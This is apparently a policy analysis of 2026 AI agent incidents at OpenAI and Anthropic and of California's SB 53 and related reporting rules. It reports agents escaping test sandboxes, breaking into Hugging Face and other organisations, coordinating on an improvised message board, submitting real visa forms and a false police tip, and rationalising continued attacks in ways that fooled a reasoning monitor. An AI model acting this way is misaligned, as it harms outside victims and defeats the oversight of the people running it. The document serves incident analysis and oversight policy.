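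A developer that stores every conversation can still miss harm that no single conversation reveals. The spam accounts became visible only when Clio compared their requests. Someone who splits a harmful project across several companies' chatbots would be harder to catch, because each company has only some of the conversations. A user may also come to depend on a chatbot over months of conversations that all look harmless, and a sample that includes only one of them won't reveal the dependence.

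Discrimination can be just as hard to find. Suppose a chatbot advises men to ask for a salary of $62,000 and equally qualified women $59,000. Both answers look sensible, neither user has a reason to complain, and Clio would probably group both conversations under salary negotiations. The developer could find the gap by sending the model pairs of requests that differ only in the person's sex and comparing the answers.

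## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: missed alerts and searches of stored records

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems and acted on real websites without permission. Most of these incidents happened during testing and internal use, not in public products. They are relevant here because the companies published an unusually full record of who knew what and when.

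The models were working as agents. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them away from other systems. When a test measures hacking ability, developers also switch off the safeguards that block hacking in the public version, to find out what the model can do without them. The sandbox is then the main protection for other people's systems.

### OpenAI's eight weeks of warnings

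ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model finds and exploits weaknesses in software. In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test several models, including a research model it did not intend to release. Agents stuck on their tasks left the sandbox to look for answers and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did a smaller share.

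The dates below come from a technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, both published by OpenAI on 26 August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response are still unaware of the message board in early July |
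| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace the activity to ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down an internal software service, and responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it | OpenAI opens a security incident, takes the service offline and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | | Testing resumes |
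| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach | The next day, OpenAI asks whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raises another alert | Responders start to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the breach | It informs Hugging Face, and tells the public a day later |

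OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer that might have been a victim. OpenAI discovered three days later that its own agents were involved.

The detection delay was nine days if measured from the break-in on 11 July, but almost eight weeks if measured from 26 May, when agents first reached the internet without permission. As with the lender's call handler, the delay also depends on whose knowledge counts as detection, because some OpenAI staff had seen the forbidden access at about the time it began.

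### Failure to detect and failure to escalate

OpenAI failed to detect what its agents were doing between 8 and 19 July. It already had software that monitored models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes as it works) for signs of misconduct. This software covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests.

The earlier mistakes were different because people had received the warnings. On 27 June the security tool raised an alert, and responders investigated it, linked it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board. The decision to let the run continue was a failure of escalation that better monitoring software would not have prevented.

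Staff may have had understandable reasons for that decision. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so suspicious activity may have looked like a sign that the test was working. There was also no known victim outside OpenAI, and a laboratory that stopped every test after an odd alert would finish few of them.

That defence is much weaker for the restart on 7 July. By then responders had evidence that someone had taken over an internal service, and they treated this as a security fault. They removed exposed credentials, blocked the weakness and reported it to the software's maker. These repairs were sensible but did not address why the agents were looking for weaknesses. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board. Within about a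 day of the restart, agents were back on the internet, and they soon had a new board.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its shorter post that they "should have". The second wording accepts slightly more blame and is fairer for July, because a restart after a takeover needs the approval of someone who has seen all the earlier warnings, and OpenAI apparently had no procedure to ensure that.

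### The 30-minute rule

In June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a system that alerts security and research staff, at any hour in the most severe cases. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are now expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI is also writing a protocol for misbehaviour by its models. It will list which teams must respond and which behaviour staff must escalate, such as attempts to get round a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also specify who may pause a run, who decides whether to tell affected outsiders and who approves a restart. Much of the supporting software was still under development in August, including a tool to stop tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

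The events of 19 July suggest what the rule might achieve. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access credentials, and took administrator control of a research cluster. If staff had received the alert at once and paused the runs 30 minutes later, they would have done so about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

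However, the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and staff might have ranked this one lower because it concerned unusual use of internal accounts. The ranking of alerts therefore matters as much as the time limit, and OpenAI should check its ranking against the alerts it received in June and July.

OpenAI calculated that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but during its investigation OpenAI had specifically improved the monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so the result may not hold for a different kind of incident.

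The monitor must now run on all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This closes the gap in coverage, but it will also produce more alerts for people to review, and reviewers sometimes dismiss valid ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Internal auditors at either company could help by regularly having someone else review a sample of dismissed alerts.

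### Anthropic's first search

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the search on 23 July and stopped all hacking tests that day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July they had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. They began notifying the affected organisations and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, on 27 July, and published their report on 30 July.

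In each incident, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. The model then used credentials from one of them, which belonged to a security company.
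- An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so Anthropic took up to about three months to find them. The two organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything themselves.

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but mostly checked samples of transcripts afterwards. A transcript is the stored record of a model's reasoning and actions in one run. The three incidents involved six runs. If Anthropic had checked a random tenth of the 141,006 runs, it would have had slightly less than an even chance of including at least one of the six. The formula for rare behaviour predicts this problem.

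### The fourth incident and the wider search

The July search missed a fourth incident. To save time, Anthropic had relied on AI agents for the search, and they missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator that was to investigate the incidents. They included the fourth incident, a break-in in January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

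The figure of 141,006 does not show that the search was thorough, because it excludes the runs that Anthropic had wrongly left out. Banks have the same difficulty with model inventories, since nobody validates a model that is missing from the list. Preparing records for an outsider gave staff a reason to go through them again.

Anthropic then cast a much wider net:

| | July search | Wider search, reported on 9 September |
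|---|---|---|
| Records | 141,006 test runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| Scope | Hacking tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet | Also many other tests, training tasks and logs of agents working for other agents |
| Method | AI agents searched the transcripts | A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged |
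| Result | Three incidents | The four known incidents, and no others of similar or worse severity |

The first stage set aside 98% of the records. People could not have done the second stage, because reviewing 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would take one person about 770,000 hours, or nearly 400 years of full-time work.

The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is useful but weak evidence that it works. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. It could learn more by planting 100 invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. If the search found 90, Anthropic could expect it to miss some real incidents too.

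When Claude reviews Claude's transcripts, it may accept the model's own mistaken account of what happened. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's persuasive claim that everything was simulated. The wider search did flag that transcript. Still, it would be sensible to add a separate reviewer that looks at what a model did without reading its reasons.

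Anthropic generally keeps transcripts of its tests, and in August it needed some that were about seven months old. If it had kept them for only six months, the EU's minimum for logs of high-risk systems, the January transcript might no longer have existed.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a fault in what the model itself is inclined to do. Claude had been given false information about its surroundings. Anthropic believed Claude thought the real systems it reached were part of the exercise, as Claude had written in its reasoning.

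By 9 September Anthropic's researchers had tested this explanation in several ways, and the company no longer accepted it. Anthropic admitted that it had been too quick to treat Claude's stated beliefs as its real ones.

The researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from chosen points and edited the evidence the model saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model individual results from the run without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless in pursuing its task and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to carry on, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

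The research model's good behaviour also looked less reassuring. In July, Anthropic had been cautiously optimistic because its newest model stopped attacking after identifying its target as real. But when researchers reran parts of that transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

A separate case suggests that the configuration error was not the only cause. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on hacking tests of Mythos 5 in which it had deliberately switched on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model still went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

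The remedy depends on the explanation. If the only fault is an open connection, Anthropic can close it and resume testing. But if the model also tends to explain away evidence, the same thing could happen in a correctly configured system that legitimately needs internet access. Anthropic has therefore added pre-release tests for this behaviour. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still acted in similar ways about 30% of the time.

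Anthropic's haste is partly defensible. It published six days after finding the incidents, and victims and other developers benefited from hearing early. The EU's reporting rules for high-risk systems allow an incomplete first report for the same reason. But a first report can describe what happened without giving a cause, and early explanations are hard to retract. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers the September assessment but still repeats the July explanation that Claude was misinformed and "the model believed it".

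### New rules for tests

Anthropic has admitted that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has now added software that watches for attempts to leave a sandbox and for unexpected internet access. The software blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

This is stricter than OpenAI's 30-minute rule, because nothing continues while staff decide. Automatic blocking makes sense in a test, where a false alarm only wastes some computing time and perhaps spoils a result. A hospital or bank would have to think harder before letting software cut off a system that people depend on.

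Outside firms that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to commit to similar precautions. They should check before every test that the sandbox is sealed, monitor the test as it runs and state which systems are in scope. Anthropic also wants boundaries written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". Earlier prompts included the false statement that Claude had no internet access.

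Testers should also confirm that each task can be solved, because an agent that can't succeed within the rules, and has learned never to give up, is more likely to look for a way round them. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the Hugging Face incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

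### Visa forms and a false police tip

The September search had ruled out only cases as serious as the four break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described some less serious cases. Claude had run commands on a server that it should have left alone, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed restricted data and bypassed limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local governments. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and did not name the organisations.

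News reports gave more detail on two of the cases. Cross (2026) reported in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load. If those dates are right, Anthropic either had not noticed the May applications by August or had not stopped the behaviour that produced them.

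The other case happened on 18 July. Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, writing "I may have information regarding this case", as quoted in Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

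The police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found that their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so the website's control stopped the tip, rather than one of Anthropic's. It was a near miss, since a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

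Detecting and reporting a bogus tip from an Anthropic AI model took 81 days. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reported that the police complained about the wait. Companies should give separate dates for finding a problem and for telling the people affected, so that readers can see whether a delay came from inadequate monitoring or from failing to report a known problem promptly.

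Anthropic began its July search five days after the tip, but searched only hacking tests. Inventing tasks for web pages involved live websites belonging to strangers and a model that could press "submit", though it presumably seemed much less dangerous than hacking. When deciding what to monitor, a developer should consider what an agent can reach as well as what the test is about.

Anthropic attributed most of the October cases to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The company is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. It has also cut off live web access for all internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This makes the tests less realistic, but it protects outsiders even when nobody is watching the run.

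### How much credit the companies deserve

OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the breach itself. Hugging Face had already announced it, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI internal service among the traces, so they would probably have identified the source soon. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

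That criticism fits the August report less well. Outsiders would probably never have learned about the May sighting or the decision of 27 June if OpenAI had not published them, and neither is flattering. But OpenAI published under pressure. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for the details, and Fortune (2026) noted on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report appeared 36 days after the first disclosure.

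Anthropic's disclosures were more voluntary. At least two of its victims had noticed nothing and might otherwise never have known. Anthropic also reported the fourth incident, corrected its own explanation and released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis.

Anthropic began looking for incidents of its own only after another company's models had broken into Hugging Face. The records of these incidents had been available since January and April, and the first search took two days. If Anthropic had run such a search at the end of each month, it could have found the January break-in within weeks and the first of the others by the end of April. It might then have closed the open connection before some of the later attacks. Checking whether a supposedly sealed test had reached the internet would have been enough, and would not have required anyone to foresee biased reasoning.

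Both companies therefore deserve more credit for publishing their findings than for how they made them. But critics should avoid making disclosure riskier for developers than saying nothing. A developer that has reported no such incidents may have had none, or may never have searched, and outsiders can't tell which. The same is true of New York employers that post no bias audit. Whatever the law requires, developers could reduce this doubt by searching their records on a fixed schedule and publishing the scope, method and result each time, even when they find nothing.

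## California's SB 53: checking developers against their own published frameworks

California already requires large AI developers to report some incidents, but not the ones that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires each large developer to write and publish its own safety rules and allows the state to fine developers that break theirs.

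### What the law requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial online copy of the law's full text. The law applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

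The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

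| Subject | What a large developer must do | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish its rules for managing catastrophic risk, follow them and review them every year | Everyone |
| Release of a model | Publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Everyone, apart from permitted redactions |
| Internal use | Send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses | The Office of Emergency Services |
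| Critical safety incident | Report it within 15 days of discovering it | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report it within 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |

Incident reports and internal-use summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report on incidents, without naming the companies.

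Fines depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Only the state's attorney general can seek these fines, and only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

Failing to follow its own published framework is one of the violations a developer can commit under SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that developers hold much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims.

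SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on checking them. It does not require anyone to inspect a developer or audit its compliance. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final text does not include them.

### Whistleblower protection

The state has no inspectors, so it relies heavily on employees to report when a developer has broken its framework. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing covered employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to each person who uses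 it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

An employee who sues has a fairly strong position. For example, once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

However, SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The San Francisco Public Press reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. An engineer on another team who learns of a skipped safety test can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation. But if she sees a danger that breaks no rule, SB 53 does not protect her. The on-call staff who handled OpenAI's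 June alert might have been unsure whether they were covered, and that kind of doubt tends to discourage people from reporting.

### The Midas Project's allegation

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, with the releases of the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported the allegation in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

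In May, OpenAI had published the framework that SB 53 requires, called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It defines three tiers for every risk except manipulation. At the second tier for loss of control, for example, a model does long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when software monitors its reasoning.

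The table compares the framework with what OpenAI published alongside the three models, mainly safety reports called system cards.

| OpenAI's framework | What OpenAI published with the models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | No tier for any risk |
| It currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | Evaluations under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which does not assess loss of control, according to the Midas Project |
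| It records the results in a model report and publishes details in system cards or other reports at launch | System cards with no section matching any of the four risks |

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer framework explains how its practices align with regulation. The newer framework also states that the two documents together describe OpenAI's practices.

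This defence is reasonable for cyber risk. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" in that category, the highest level in the older policy, so readers learned how dangerous it considered the model. Omitting a tier number from the newer framework made little difference to them, and the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" arguably allowed the omission.

The defence is much weaker for loss of control. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it conducts under its framework. If OpenAI assessed this risk, it should have published a summary. If it did not, it failed to do what it describes in its framework. OpenAI could point out that it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, but that caveat applies to the tiers, and OpenAI still states in the framework that it estimates the risk.

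Sincerely misreading the framework would not fully protect OpenAI either. SB 53 separately bans misleading statements about compliance, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception could protect OpenAI's claim to have complied, but it doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. If a court found a violation and counted each release once, the fines could total up to $3 million.

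### Whether the law rewards vague promises

Suppose two developers each release a model without testing whether it can evade human control. The first had promised in its framework to run a named test before every release and publish the score, while the second had promised only to consider the risk "as appropriate". The first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although both exposed the public to the same risk. Developers therefore have a legal reason to keep their commitments vague.

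OpenAI has already benefited from unclear wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated as a high cyber risk, without the safeguards against deception and sabotage that its policy required. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. OpenAI also conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for safety frameworks.

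The law does limit vagueness in some ways. A framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection against theft and risks from internal use. A developer that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, so the public can at least see what changed. This matters because developers do weaken their commitments. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain limits.

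But a company can cover all ten subjects and commit to very little. OpenAI's framework states that staff escalate and remedy potential incidents "as appropriate" under an internal response plan. It sets no time limit and doesn't specify who must stop a test. The 30-minute rule that OpenAI announced in August is far more precise. If OpenAI put that rule in its framework, the attorney general could fine it for missing the deadline. The law therefore gives OpenAI a reason to leave its most precise commitments out of the framework.

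Requiring a minimum level of detail would remove most of this advantage. For each catastrophic risk, a framework could have to name the test, the result that triggers action, the person who decides and the date by which the company publishes the outcome. Developers would still choose their own tests, and an outsider could check whether they had run them. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law. A test named in a public framework may be out of date within months, but the developer can replace it as long as it publishes its reasons.

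### What the Attorney General has done

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating OpenAI over its escaped agents, but has not announced a case about the missing risk assessments. In August 2026 he announced a formal investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face. At the end of September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He also said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

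On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had left their test environment. It also says that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the allegations.

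The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state claims that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If this is accurate, the state has had trouble getting records even with subpoenas, and getting them will be harder under a system that relies on developers' own summaries.

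The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. One practical reason to use the older laws is that the attorney general wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53's penalties section provides only for fines. Another is that OpenAI's failure to report the Hugging Face break-in to the state probably did not violate SB 53.

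### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

State officials said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law recognises four types of critical safety incident, and three of them clearly don't fit:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face break-in |
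|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury | No known death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | A cyberattack without human oversight, but far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

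A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

Only the fourth type requires no actual harm. OpenAI's agents got round controls, but breaking out through a software flaw isn't necessarily deception. The state would also have to show that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the fourth type of incident, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. The officials' conclusion is still defensible because the law refers to "deceptive techniques" and sets a high bar for risk.

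SB 53's release rules would not have helped either. They require a developer to publish a risk summary when it makes a model available to others, but OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that did most of the hacking. For unreleased models, the public depends on the confidential summaries of internal use. OpenAI's framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight.

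State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED soon after the break-in that he still considered the law strong. By September, Pho reported, Wiener was arguing that Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed the senator's earlier, stricter bill.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*. New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets up an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. A shorter deadline helps little if developers have reasons not to report, and Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the RAISE Act gives some companies such reasons. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

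Matias and Zhang also object to using the amount of computing power that went into a model to decide which developers are covered. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Developers of such models may fall well below the thresholds. SB 53 has the same weakness, although California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions.

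The EU's rules require more of developers after release than SB 53 does. SB 53 requires a new report only for a new or substantially modified model. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the Code, according to OpenAI's framework, OpenAI must update the risk report for its most capable models if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting a model's risks no longer hold, for example after a serious incident. It also decides every six months whether an update is due.

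The Code also has a lower threshold for reporting incidents. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara. California did not require such a notice. However, EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons between developers, according to the brief. The detailed public account of the incident still came from OpenAI.

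### Reporting near misses and internal tests

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents.

Under such a duty with a 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have had until about 10 June to report the forbidden internet access that staff noticed in late May. That was a month before the break-in at Hugging Face began. The report alone would not have stopped anything, but to write it, someone would have had to gather the warnings in one place, which OpenAI had still not done when it restarted the tests in July.

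GovAI's other proposals address what happens after a report:

- Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided what to investigate about themselves, and GovAI notes that the limited scope of such voluntary inquiries left important questions open.
- Developers would need a more reliable way to attribute an agent's actions, so that they recognise their own agents sooner than OpenAI did.
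- The law would specify which data developers must keep, which could protect evidence like the message board that OpenAI erased by accident.
- Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure. Someone would check that they had done so, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry.

OpenAI once opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to frontier models during training and evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

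That definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in. It would probably not cover the takeover of OpenAI's own internal service a week earlier, because the takeover did not threaten any outsider's security. It also would not cover the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, because the model only filled in a public form. GovAI's broader wording is better for prevention, because the internal takeover was one of the last clear warnings before agents attacked another company.

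### The case against wider duties

A badly chosen reporting threshold could overwhelm the state with trivial reports. Agents often run into restrictions, and most attempts to get round them achieve nothing. The first scan in Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and the search found four serious incidents. If every flag were a reportable near miss, the Office of Emergency Services would receive about 2.3 million reports for each serious incident. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, stresses that information should be timely, useful and sent to the right people.

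A narrower trigger would avoid most of this. Developers could report whenever an agent reaches a system it had no permission to use, or takes control of one of the developer's own. Attempts that the sandbox blocked could go into a yearly count. If one company filed 80 reports a year and each took 40 hours to prepare, the work would occupy fewer than two full-time employees. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford that, though a small developer might struggle.

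Legal exposure is a harder problem, because a company that expects its reports to become evidence against it has good reason to describe each event as narrowly as possible, or to avoid searching its records at all. The attorney general's complaint against OpenAI uses the company's own admission of more than 80 losses of control, and other developers are probably aware of this. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests but does not stop the attorney general from using them.

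Safe harbours are the usual answer. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and GovAI suggests piloting such protection. The protection should be limited so that a company can't use a quick report to escape responsibility for careless testing. It could spare a developer a fine for a near miss that it reported promptly and fully, but leave victims free to sue for damage. A developer that hid an incident, or left out what its staff knew, would lose the protection.

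Companies can also voluntarily report incidents that fall below the law's threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory and voluntary reports with a channel for the public, and creating an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. California already lets anyone report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, so the state should read reports from victims at least as carefully as those from developers.

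## Internal audit and embedded outside assessors at AI developers

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but California does not send inspectors to check on-site. On-site checks are therefore left to the developers' own staff and any outsiders they choose to admit. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both announced agreements with embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access to some of a developer's staff, systems and records.

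### Who decides and who checks at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023, and the company describes it as voluntary. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as current on 2 December. It was the third new version since late April, so anyone checking a decision from that spring must work out which version applied. Anthropic publishes recent versions with the changes marked, which makes this easier.

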